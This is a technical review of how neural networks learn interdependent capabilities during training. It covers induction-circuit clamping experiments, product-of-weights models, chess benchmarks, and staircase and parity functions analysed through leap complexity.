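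The supplied part may also differ from the one the network would have learned on its own. Singh and colleagues gave a new network the first layer of a trained one and trained only the second layer. The new network learned much faster when both networks had started from the same random weights than when their starting weights differed. Each supplied layer did the right computation, but it represented the results along its own directions, which the second layer had to learn. Testing only a badly matched first layer would therefore underestimate how much the first layer helps.

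The researchers then supplied the activations directly, which created other problems. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous word barely changed the timing of learning, but forcing all eight to do so made learning far slower, probably because some heads had been helping in other ways. Supplying activations can also make the task easier than usual, as the researchers admit it did slightly in one version of the experiment, where the network received the information about previous words separately from everything else.

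A network may also form fewer features for an ability that is already built in. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a built-in copying head copied better than ordinary models but formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. If a later feature relied on induction heads for something other than copying, building in the copying head might hinder that feature's development.

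### Chess moves and checkmate

BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a task where the model must find a chess move that gives immediate checkmate. According to Chen and colleagues, only large models could do this accurately, but models got steadily better at offering legal moves before reaching that size. The BIG-Bench researchers proposed that finding checkmate depended on being able to make legal moves. Chen and colleagues go further and cite this as a case where one capability depends on *first learning* another.

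The results don't support "first learning", because they compare separately trained models of different sizes, and a small finished network is not an early checkpoint of a larger one. The comparison doesn't show when either skill emerges during training, and nobody blocked either skill to see what happened to the other. A large model might learn legal moves and checkmates together, or learn a few common checkmates before it can move legally in most positions.

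The scoring would put legal moves ahead anyway, because every checkmating move is legal. If a model makes a legal move in 40 per cent of a set of positions, its checkmate score on that set is at most 40 per cent. This is an extreme case of the problem with composite tasks.

*Galactica* (2022), a paper on a language model for science, also reports checkmate results by model size. Accuracy rose from 0.54 per cent for the smallest model, with 125 million weights, to 3.03 per cent for the largest, with 120 billion, but it fell at two of the four steps up in size.

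*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) comes closer to answering the question. It varied the number of chess examples used to fine-tune two small language models, then scored them on legal moves and on legal moves that gave check or checkmate. This shows how both scores change with the amount of training. But the check and checkmate score counts only legal moves, so a model can't score on it without making legal moves, and a difference in timing still wouldn't show that one skill helped with the other.

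A better test would give the model a list of legal moves and ask which one is checkmate, so that it could succeed without knowing the rules for legal moves. Researchers could then train one model on every move in ordinary games and another on the same games with only the checkmates counted in the loss. If the second model learned to pick out checkmates later than the first, that would be evidence of dependence, but not necessarily on legal moves, because the second model would also have had less practice at keeping track of the pieces. To narrow this down, researchers could first train a model on random legal moves, which teach the rules without teaching good play, and then count how many examples of checkmate it needed.

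## Circuit parts that are useful only together

Copying by induction heads is much simpler than finding checkmate, and researchers have been able to study the parts of the circuit separately while networks were learning it. Each part lowers the loss only to the extent that the others already work. A model with two weights is enough to show how this affects learning.

### Two weights and their product

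Let the network's output be the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, and let the correct output be 1. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2.$$

If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1 - ab).$$

The term $1 - ab$ is the remaining error, which is the same for both weights. The factor in front of it is the other weight, so each weight hardly moves while the other is small, even if the error is large.

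Suppose both weights start at 0.01. They then stay equal, and their product $p = ab$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(1-p), \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{2t}, \qquad p_0 = 0.0001.$$

The product reaches one half at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9999$, about 4.6 units of time. With a step size of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps. After two units the loss has fallen by only about 1 per cent, but between about 3.5 and 5.7 units the product climbs from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss curve therefore has a plateau followed by a sudden drop, although the data and the learning rule stay the same throughout.

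If $b$ is fixed at 1 instead, $a$ changes at the rate $1 - a$ and reaches one half after about 0.7 units of time. Learning is fastest at the start, so there is no plateau. If $b$ is fixed at 0, $a$ never changes. The same holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped, so each weight depends on the other.

A third weight makes the plateau much longer. With $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$ and all three weights starting at 0.01, the product $abc$ takes about 99 units of time to reach one half. Fixing one weight at 1 cuts this to 4.6 units, and fixing two cuts it to 0.7. An experimenter who supplied one part of a three-part circuit would therefore still see a plateau followed by a drop, but the drop would come sooner.

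### How the induction circuit copies

Take the text "Ada Lovelace met Babbage. Ada" and treat each word as one token. An induction circuit predicts "Lovelace" in four steps:

1. At "Lovelace", a *previous-token head* in an early layer attends to the word before. It adds to the representation of "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came just before it.
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer produces a query for words that follow "Ada".
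3. The key for "Lovelace" matches this query, so the induction head puts most of its attention there.
4. The head passes on the value for "Lovelace", which raises the probability of that word coming next.

The circuit resembles the two weights because an attention head multiplies each value by the attention it receives. Attending to the right word is useless if the head's output doesn't make that word more likely. A head that copies perfectly but attends to every word equally will mostly promote wrong words. The head also can't attend to the right word without the information from the previous-token head.

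Researchers had seen the sudden drop before anyone separated the parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The loss curve also had a bump, and the researchers called these changes together a *phase change*. One-layer models had no bump and formed no induction heads.

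Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that no previous-token head was necessary. They mixed the key of each word with the key of the word before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With these "smeared" keys, a single head can search for the word after "Ada". One-layer models gained the ability they had lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier. Because smeared keys change training, this result is better evidence about development than an ablation would be.

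Şahin and colleagues found that the gap between early and late tokens mostly reflects copying, but that matters little here because copying is the ability in question. A bigger limitation is that smeared keys supply only one part of the circuit, so they don't show whether the other parts also depend on each other.

### Supplying the parts one at a time

Singh and colleagues separated the parts in a small transformer, for which an ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. It had two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. The task used images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained images of two characters, each followed by its label, and then a new query image of one of those characters for the network to label. The researchers used 50 characters and assigned labels at random from a set of five in every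 sequence, so memorising which label went with which character did not help and the network had to look up the answer in the sequence.

The network first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it about 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five labels. The loss plateaued for a while, then fell almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The trained network could also label characters not in its training data.

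To find out what delayed learning, the researchers used *clamping*. At every training step, they set chosen activations to the values a perfect component would produce and let gradient descent train everything else. They took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control living neurons with light. In the main experiments, they left only one second-layer head active.

They divided the circuit into five steps: attending to the previous token, copying it forward, reading the right information into the second layer, matching the query to a key, and copying the label to the output. Based on the results, they grouped these steps into three subcircuits: the first-layer computation, matching, and copying.

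| What the researchers clamped | What the network still had to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop: about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything except where to attend in the first layer | Largely the same as with no clamp |
| The whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying | A much sharper phase change: about 75,000 iterations |
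| Copying | The first-layer computation and matching | A short plateau, then a quick drop: about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer computation and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential fall |
| The first-layer computation and copying | Matching | A nearly exponential fall |

The "iterations" seem to be training sequences, which the network processed 32 at a time.

These results are close to what the product of three weights predicts. The phase change is shorter but still present with one subcircuit in place, and gone or nearly gone with two. Fixing only the attention to the previous token does little because the first layer must also pass on that token's information in a form the second layer can use. This also helps explain the result with smeared keys, which put the previous token's information directly into the key instead of only directing a head's attention to it.

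Singh and colleagues worked out a version of the product model with vectors in place of single weights. When all the vectors are zero, the model is at a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in one of those directions lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ if there are two vectors, but only $\varepsilon^3$ if there are three. The slope near this point is therefore much flatter with three vectors than with two.

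The division into three isn't perfect. No clamp in the paper leaves the first-layer computation to develop alone, so there is no direct evidence that it would develop smoothly. The first layer also does more than attend to the previous token. In the finished network, three of its heads did this. When the researchers removed the other five but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34 per cent, so those five had been helping with copying. Still, the main clamping results held across five sets of random starting weights.

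### Partial and reversed parts

Clamping can also supply a part at less than full strength. In the two-weight model, if $b$ is fixed at some value between 0 and 1, the product approaches 1 at a rate of $b^2$, so a weak partner still helps, but learning is slower. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect when they clamped one head's attention to favour the correct label to different degrees. The weaker the preference, the slower the network learned. With no preference, the usual phase change returned because the network used its other heads.

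They then forced the head to attend *only* to the wrong label, and learning became fast and smooth again. The network copied both labels from the sequence and subtracted the wrong one. The two-weight model also has this solution. If $b$ is fixed at $-1$, $a$ moves towards $-1$, and the product is still 1. With five labels, the network didn't find this solution without the clamp. So copying can develop from more than one form of matching, as long as the matching signal is usable, and what it learns depends on that signal.

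### What checkpoints miss

Copying improves smoothly when matching is in place from the start of training. Singh and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, in which they inserted perfect matching into checkpoints from an ordinary run and measured the loss. With this method, copying appeared to emerge in a phase change of its own. Copying did improve abruptly in the ordinary run, but the method did not reveal that the other parts of the circuit were the cause.

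The effects of changing the data can be just as hard to interpret without isolating the subcircuits. By letting one subcircuit develop at a time, the researchers found that extra characters delayed learning by slowing matching, while extra labels delayed it by slowing copying. With only the first layer clamped, both changes caused a delay, and the researchers couldn't tell the reasons apart. Extra labels had a less regular effect than extra characters. With some starting weights, the full network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

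### Why several heads form when one is enough

The networks with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. In the trained network with all eight heads, the strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, about the same as the other seven together.

The product model may explain why extra heads speed up learning. In this model, two weights that start at 0.03 reach a product of one half in 3.5 units of time, while two that start at 0.01 take 4.6. A layer with eight heads has eight chances of starting with one that is already slightly useful. Consistent with this, the head that learned fastest on its own became the strongest in the full network. This also tended to happen with different starting weights.

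This doesn't explain why the weaker heads keep developing afterwards. Singh and colleagues considered whether these heads correct the strongest head's mistakes and found mixed evidence. Some were better at copying the labels the strongest head copied badly. But on the sequences the strongest head got wrong, the other heads mostly did worse than usual too, which suggests those sequences were harder.

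### Which part comes first

The clamping experiments support the view that the parts of the circuit depend on each other during learning, rather than being learned in the order in which the finished circuit uses them. The finished circuit first looks at the previous token, then uses that information to match and copy. During training, supplying the first layer speeds up learning of the rest, but so does supplying copying, and learning to match helps little while copying is weak.

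Circuit parts that are useful only together can still develop in a regular order. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a simplified two-layer transformer whose induction circuit reduces to three adjustable numbers, one for copying, one for matching, and one for attending from a label to the item just before it. Under the paper's assumptions, these numbers always pass one half in that order during training, which is the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them.

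Untrained attention is slightly useful because it averages everything in the context, including the correct label. Copying this average is slightly better than predicting nothing, so the network learns to copy first. Once copying works, attending to the correct label improves predictions. The untrained first layer already passes a faint trace of each item to its label, which is enough for matching to begin. Training then strongly favors sharpening the first layer. If the context contains $N$ pairs of items and labels, the time until copying emerges grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for matching and the sharpened first layer grow in proportion to $N^2$.

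The plateau in the Omniglot experiment fits this explanation. A network that chooses between the two labels in the sequence has begun to copy from the context before it can identify the correct one. So the parts can be of some use separately, and a small difference in how useful each one is alone can determine which develops first. The two-weight model is very sensitive to such a head start. If $a$ begins at 0.5 and $b$ at 0.01, the product reaches one half after about 1.3 units instead of 4.6.

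The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that only the final answer counts towards the loss. Ordinary language models meet neither condition and may well learn the parts in a different order. In ordinary text, the previous word also helps with predictions that don't involve copying, such as the last word of a common three-word phrase. A previous-token head might therefore form to help with those predictions before matching begins. The dependence would then run mostly in one direction, and "first A, then B" would be a fair description after all.

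### Evidence from larger models

Clamping a language model with billions of weights throughout training would be a much bigger undertaking, and the recent work on larger models tests the account less directly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether the time of the phase change is predictable before training starts. They varied the number of texts per update, $B$, and the length of each text in tokens, $C$, and fitted a formula for the number of tokens $N_{\text{tok}}$ that a model has read when induction heads emerge:

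$$N_{\text{tok}} = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With texts of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens at 16 texts per update and about 407 million at 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, roughly 780 instead of 2,800. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

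That makes it more plausible that results from small transformers are relevant to the timing in large ones. But the formula doesn't test whether the parts depend on each other, and two of the findings fit the simple models poorly. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads emerged after fewer updates when texts were longer, whereas longer contexts slow learning in the three-number model. This is probably because a longer stretch of real text contains more repetition and more words to predict, while a longer context in the simplified task only adds wrong answers. They also found that more repeated word pairs led to stronger induction heads but didn't significantly change when the heads emerged, whereas in the product model a stronger signal for the whole circuit would shorten the plateau.

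*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablations in two trained language models of about a billion weights each. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B cut its accuracy on a copying test from 4.05 per cent to zero, and removing nine from OLMo 1B cut it from 1 per cent to zero. Removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce accuracy. These results are evidence of run-time dependence, but the starting accuracies were very low, and the ablations don't show how the heads developed.

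Şahin and colleagues intervened during training. Their billion-weight model trained with little reward for copying formed fewer and weaker induction heads and had no sharp phase change. They also trained a stricter version whose loss left out near-repeats as well, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It copied even less well, with an accuracy on repeated random sequences 89 per cent below the ordinary model's. So the circuit develops fully only when training rewards copying. These results don't show whether the circuit's parts need one another, but the same models could help to answer that. If the previous-token heads were as strong as usual in the model trained with little reward for copying, they must have had another use, and the induction heads would depend on them more than they depend on the induction heads. If the previous-token heads were weaker too, that would be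 evidence for mutual dependence.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten public checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters and found that previous-token and induction heads both appear within roughly the first 2 per cent of training. The checkpoints are too far apart to show reliably which came first. For example, the earliest OLMoE checkpoint comes after 20 billion of about 5 trillion training tokens, and induction heads are already present in it.

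Xu also compared the heads in the induction circuit when it formed with those in it at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit at either time were in it at both. Some of the early heads came to attend mainly to the first token of the text, and ablating them no longer affected copying. Others came to detect repeated words and still contributed, although the test for induction heads no longer identified them. An ablation study of only the final induction heads would miss both groups, including heads that may have been essential when the circuit formed.

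## Simple features that make complex ones learnable

The parts of an induction circuit have to develop more or less together. Dependence can also run in one direction, when a network learns a simple feature that is useful on its own and that feature makes a more complex one learnable. Researchers have analyzed this most precisely for inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s.

### Functions written as sums of products

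Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and each number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct output depends on only a few of them, which the network has to find. Call these $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the variables, and two examples are enough to show the main idea:

$$h_1 = z_1 z_2 z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3.$$

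The first function, $h_1$, is a *parity*. It equals −1 when an odd number of the three variables are −1, and +1 otherwise. Parities are hard to learn because knowing only some of the variables doesn't help predict the output. For example, someone who knows $z_1$ and $z_2$ but not $z_3$ can't predict $h_1$ better than chance.

The function $h_2$ contains the same parity, but a network can learn it in stages. A network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 3 on $h_2$. Learning the term $z_1$ reduces the error to 2, learning $z_1 z_2$ reduces it to 1, and learning the last term reduces it to 0. Functions of this kind are called staircases.

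A method that only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features does not benefit from these stages. It needs at least on the order of $d^3$ examples for either function. Neural networks can learn $h_2$ from fewer examples because they change their features as they learn.

### The merged-staircase property

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which functions a network can learn in this way. A function has the property if there is an order for its products in which each one adds at most one variable that hasn't appeared before. If $S_i$ is the set of variables in the $i$-th product, this means

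$$\lvert S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1}) \rvert \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The function $h_2$ has the property, but $h_1$ doesn't because its only product introduces three variables at once. The function $z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_3 z_4$ also lacks it because its last product introduces two new variables.

The function $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1 z_2 z_3$ has the merged-staircase property, even though it goes straight from single variables to a product of three. An earlier definition from 2021 excluded such functions. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) restates that definition as requiring each product of two or more variables to have a matching term in the function with exactly one variable fewer. The merged version requires only that all but at most one of a product's variables appear in earlier terms. A network can therefore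 learn a long product without first learning shorter versions of it, provided other terms have led it to the right variables.

The theorem is about networks with one layer of $N$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

Here $w_j$ is the list of weights into neuron $j$, $a_j$ is its outgoing weight, and $\sigma$ is the *activation function*, a fixed smooth curve. Training uses each example once, and the number of examples is proportional to $d$. The theorem also assumes the *mean-field regime*, in which the network is so wide and its training steps so small that the neurons change almost like a continuous flow.

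Under these conditions the property is necessary, because if a function lacks it, the error stays above some fixed positive level whatever the learning rates. The property is also "nearly sufficient", meaning a network can learn a function that has it for almost every choice of non-zero coefficients in front of the products.

An exception is $z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_3 + z_2 z_4$. Swapping $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_3$ with $z_4$ leaves this function unchanged, so each neuron's weights for $z_1$ and $z_2$ grow identically, and so do its weights for $z_3$ and $z_4$. As a result, the network gives $z_2 z_3$ the same coefficient as $z_1 z_3$, even though only $z_1 z_3$ is in the function. Exceptions like this require coefficients that balance exactly. Simple staircases such as $h_2$ have no exceptions as long as every coefficient is non-zero. The proof of sufficiency applies to training the first layer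 and then the second, whereas ordinary training changes both at once.

### How one weight prepares the next

A single neuron is enough to show why the shorter products help. Suppose its weights for $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ all start at zero. This is nearly true when $d$ is large, since random starting weights are typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. At first the network's output is close to zero, so its error is simply the target $h$, and gradient descent changes each weight at the rate

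$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = a\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(z)\, z_i\, \sigma'(w \cdot z)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. While the weights are small,

$$\sigma'(w \cdot z) \approx \sigma'(0) + \sigma''(0)\,(w \cdot z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma'''(0)\,(w \cdot z)^2.$$

Two facts simplify the averages. The square of any variable is 1, and a product of different variables averages to zero.

Take the term $z_1$ in $h_2$ and its effect on $w_1$. Multiplying $z_1$ by $z_1$ gives 1, which leaves $\sigma'(0)$. For the term $z_1 z_2$ and the weight $w_2$, the multiplication leaves $z_1$, and this averages to zero unless $w \cdot z$ also contains $z_1$, that is, unless $w_1$ is non-zero. For $z_1 z_2 z_3$ and $w_3$, it leaves $z_1 z_2$, which needs both $w_1$ and $w_2$. The main contributions are therefore

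$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{from } z_1: \quad & \frac{dw_1}{dt} \approx a\,\sigma'(0)\\
\text{from } z_1 z_2: \quad & \frac{dw_2}{dt} \approx a\,\sigma''(0)\, w_1\\
\text{from } z_1 z_2 z_3: \quad & \frac{dw_3}{dt} \approx a\,\sigma'''(0)\, w_1 w_2
\end{aligned}
$$

The weight $w_1$ starts growing immediately, but $w_2$ can grow only once $w_1$ is nonzero, and $w_3$ only once both $w_1$ and $w_2$ are nonzero. If $a$ and the three derivatives all equal 1, the weights initially grow as $w_1 = t$, $w_2 = t^2/2$ and $w_3 = t^4/8$. At $t = 0.5$ they are about 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. The outgoing weights can then combine many such neurons to produce the three products.

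The activation function also needs the right shape. An ordinary sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that many older networks used, has $\sigma''(0) = 0$, so $w_1$ would not help the network learn $w_2$. In their simulations, Abbe and colleagues used a sigmoid shifted sideways. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the network learned the products of a four-step staircase in order of length.

With $h_1$ alone, the same calculation gives

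$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} \approx a\,\sigma'''(0)\, w_2 w_3,$$

and the matching equations for the other two weights. All three rates are zero at the start, so nothing moves. This is the flat starting point of the three-weight product model, and $h_1$ has no shorter term to push any of the weights away from it.

Adding the term $z_1$ doesn't fix this. In $z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3$, the weight $w_1$ grows, but $w_2$ then changes in proportion to $w_1 w_3$ and $w_3$ in proportion to $w_1 w_2$, so the growth of each still depends on the other. A simple feature helps only if it brings the network within one variable of the next product.

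Removing the shorter products from $h_2$ leaves $h_1$, so comparing the two functions is a kind of training-time intervention. The removal keeps the network from learning the simple features because they are no longer part of the target function. When the number of training examples is proportional to $d$, the dependence is strict.

### The cost of skipping steps

Real starting weights are small but not exactly zero, so a network can learn $h_1$ eventually. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimated how long this takes using *leap complexity*. To find a function's leap, put its products in the order that keeps the jumps as small as possible. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one product then adds:

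$$\text{Leap}(h) = \min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \lvert S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1}) \rvert$$

So $h_2$ has a leap of 1 and $h_1$ a leap of 3. The conjecture is that the number of training steps grows as $d^{\max(\text{Leap} - 1,\, 1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For a parity of six variables, adding shorter products makes an enormous difference:

| Target | Leap | Growth in steps | With $d = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms |
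|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \cdots z_6$ | 6 | $d^5$ | 10 billion |
| $z_1 z_2 z_3 + z_1 \cdots z_6$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| $z_1 + z_1 z_2 + \dots + z_1 \cdots z_6$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |

With unlimited training, the dependence on shorter products is only facilitating. With a realistic limit, it could easily look strict.

The formula also qualifies the 2022 result. A leap of 2 gives the same power of $d$ as a leap of 1, so $z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3$ should take longer to learn than a staircase only by logarithmic factors. Once $w_1$ has grown, $w_2$ and $w_3$ behave like the two weights in the product model, which grow exponentially and so escape from a small start fairly quickly.

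In one simulation, the target was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each including all the variables in the one before. The network had 100 inputs and 300 neurons, and both layers trained together. The error dropped four times, with plateaus in between. Learning the successive products took roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, as predicted from their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

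The general formula remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for normally distributed inputs and a particular family of targets. They trained the two layers separately, limited how large the weights could grow, and assumed a fresh example at every step. They expect that a network could learn from fewer examples if it reused them.

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, connect staircases more directly to the product model. They trained small networks on staircases with one, two and three terms and found loss curves with one, two and three drops. To predict when the drops would come, they treated each term as a product of adjustable weights. For $z_1 + z_1 z_2$, their loss is

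$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c_1\, a_1 b_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c_2\, a_1 a_2 b_2)^2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The weight $a_1$ appears in both parts. Learning $z_1$ makes $a_1$ larger, and this speeds up the growth of $a_2$ and $b_2$.

The drops came at roughly the predicted times. But under the model's assumptions, longer products have smaller constants, so $z_1 z_2$ would come later even if it shared no weight with $z_1$. The timing is therefore better evidence for the equations as a whole than for the role of the shared weight. The equations also leave out how individual neurons specialise, and they predict the loss less accurately for targets where specialisation matters a lot.

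### A parity made from smaller parities

An experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, tested whether a network learns a parity more easily when it has already learned parts of it. They trained a small network on strings of 32 bits to compute three parities at once:

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_3 \oplus x_4, \qquad y_3 = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus x_4$$

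$y_3$ equals $y_1 \oplus y_2$, where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1". This operation on 0s and 1s corresponds to multiplication on +1s and −1s. The network had two layers of weights and 50 hidden neurons. It trained on all 10,000 examples at every step with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

The network began to make progress on $y_3$ right after it reached perfect accuracy on $y_1$ and $y_2$. This could mean that it was using them, but longer parities also produce weaker gradients at the start, so the network might have learned $y_3$ last anyway. To find out, the researchers kept the first two tasks and replaced $y_3$ with a parity of four other bits, $x_5 \oplus x_6 \oplus x_7 \oplus x_8$. The network learned this control task much later than it had learned $y_3$. Progress was slow for about the first 2,000 steps and then sped up.

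The length of the parity can't explain the difference, because both versions have four bits. The experiment is good evidence that learning $y_1$ and $y_2$ made $y_3$ easier to learn, but weaker evidence that the network computed $y_3$ by combining the two smaller parities. The network has only one hidden layer, so it has no later one in which to combine them. It may instead have reused neurons that already responded to the right four bits, and the merged-staircase property suggests that this would be enough. Researchers could check by training the network on the four single bits in place of the two parities. If $y_3$ then appeared just as early, the benefit would come from learning which bits matter.

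Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, removed the simple tasks. Their inputs had 64 task bits, of which 16 mattered, in four groups of four. Another four control bits selected which groups to use. If only one control bit was on, the answer was the parity of its group, and if all four were on, it was the parity of all 16 bits.

They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on the four simple tasks and the 16-bit parity task together. Within 2 billion examples, 27 learned the 16-bit parity, most of them within about 200 million. They trained another 40 networks only on the 16-bit parity, and none learned it, even though all 2 billion examples were of that task, five times as many as in the combined training.

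Depth also helped. Of 40 networks with a single hidden layer, 19 learned the 16-bit parity alongside the simple tasks, and they took longer than deeper networks. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks compute the four small parities in one layer and combine them in the next. But networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the simple tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how common such strong effects are in other tasks.

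### Skills that arrive in order without helping each other

The main alternative is that skills are independent, and a network learns the more frequent or stronger ones first. Eric Michaud and co-authors formalized this in their 2023 quantization model, where the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the data require it. The network learns each skill abruptly, but the overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over many skills.

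Michaud's group tested this on a set of parity tasks in which each example asks for only one. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solved a simplified version exactly. If task $k$ makes up a fraction $p_k$ of the data and the correct outputs have size $S$, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,(S - a_k b_k)^2.$$

Each skill is again a product of two weights, but no two skills share a weight, so nothing the model learns about one skill affects another. If $R_k = a_k b_k$ is the strength of skill $k$ after training time $T$ with step size $\eta$, then

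$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right) e^{-2\eta\, p_k S T}}.$$

This is the S-shaped curve of the two-weight product model, except that a rare skill moves along it more slowly. The model produces plateaus, sudden jumps and a regular order even though no skill depends on another.

The model also makes good predictions. After Nam and colleagues adjusted one number to fit a two-layer network learning a single skill, the model predicted when each of five skills would emerge in a network learning all five. This is strong evidence that those skills had little effect on one another. In a transformer trained on similar tasks, the emergence time grew as $k^{1.9}$, where $k$ is the skill's rank in frequency, so the fifth skill should take about 21 times as long to emerge as the first. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't describe complex interactions between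 skills.

Their equations resemble those that Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved in 2014 for linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. When such a network learns unrelated patterns one at a time, the strength of a pattern corresponds to the frequency of a skill.

Signal strength can be hard to separate from leap complexity. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a network trained to match the sum of two neurons. The network first learns the direction midway between them, then the direction that distinguishes them. The midway direction has a leap of 1 and gives a linear signal from the start, while the other has a leap of 2 and gives a smaller, quadratic signal. This difference in signal would favour the same order even if learning the midway direction didn't help the network learn the other.

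A network can start learning one skill quickly just as it finishes another, even when the second doesn't depend on the first. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. With Adam, the rarer task improved quickly only after the network had finished learning the frequent one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, although the difference in frequency would suggest ten times as long.

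The researchers explain this with an extreme variant of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient. While the frequent task's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all of the signs. The rare task affects the updates only once that gradient has almost vanished. In their simplified model, this optimiser produced a clear handover from the frequent task to the rare one, and ordinary gradient descent did not. Because the two skills compete for updates here, removing the frequent one should make the rare one appear sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the rare skill depended on the frequent one.

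### Telling the two accounts apart

Most observations from an ordinary training run are compatible with both accounts. To tell them apart, researchers change which tasks the network trains on.

| Observation | If skills are independent | If simple skills help complex ones |
|---|---|---|
| Skills appear one after another, each in a sudden jump | Expected | Expected |
| Frequent skills appear before rare ones | Expected | Possible |
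| One skill takes off just as another is complete | Possible with optimisers such as Adam | Expected |
| A fit to one skill predicts the timing of the others | Expected | Expected only if the skills are unrelated |
| A network learns a 4-bit parity sooner if its bits belong to smaller parities it has learned | Not expected | Expected |
| Without the simple tasks, no network learns the 16-bit parity | Not expected | Expected |

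The two accounts can both be right about different sets of skills. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine them in one formula for the time to learn a skill $q$:

$$T_q(I) \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that require skill $q$, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard $q$ is to learn for a network that already has the skills in the set $I$. If $\kappa_q$ is the same whatever the network has already learned, the skills are independent. If learning another skill lowers $\kappa_q$, $q$ depends on that skill. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can compute $x^8$ by squaring three times.

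Minniti and colleagues trained networks on 64 separate parities of two bits each, and the networks generally learned the more frequent parities earlier (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). The researchers also built two-level tasks, in which each "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" task with a parity of its own, using the logical operation "not both". A network that has learned only the child's own parity can be certain of the answer half of the time and has to guess otherwise. In a related experiment, the loss on one such task plateaued at half a bit, as expected from this partial knowledge, before the network learned the other part.

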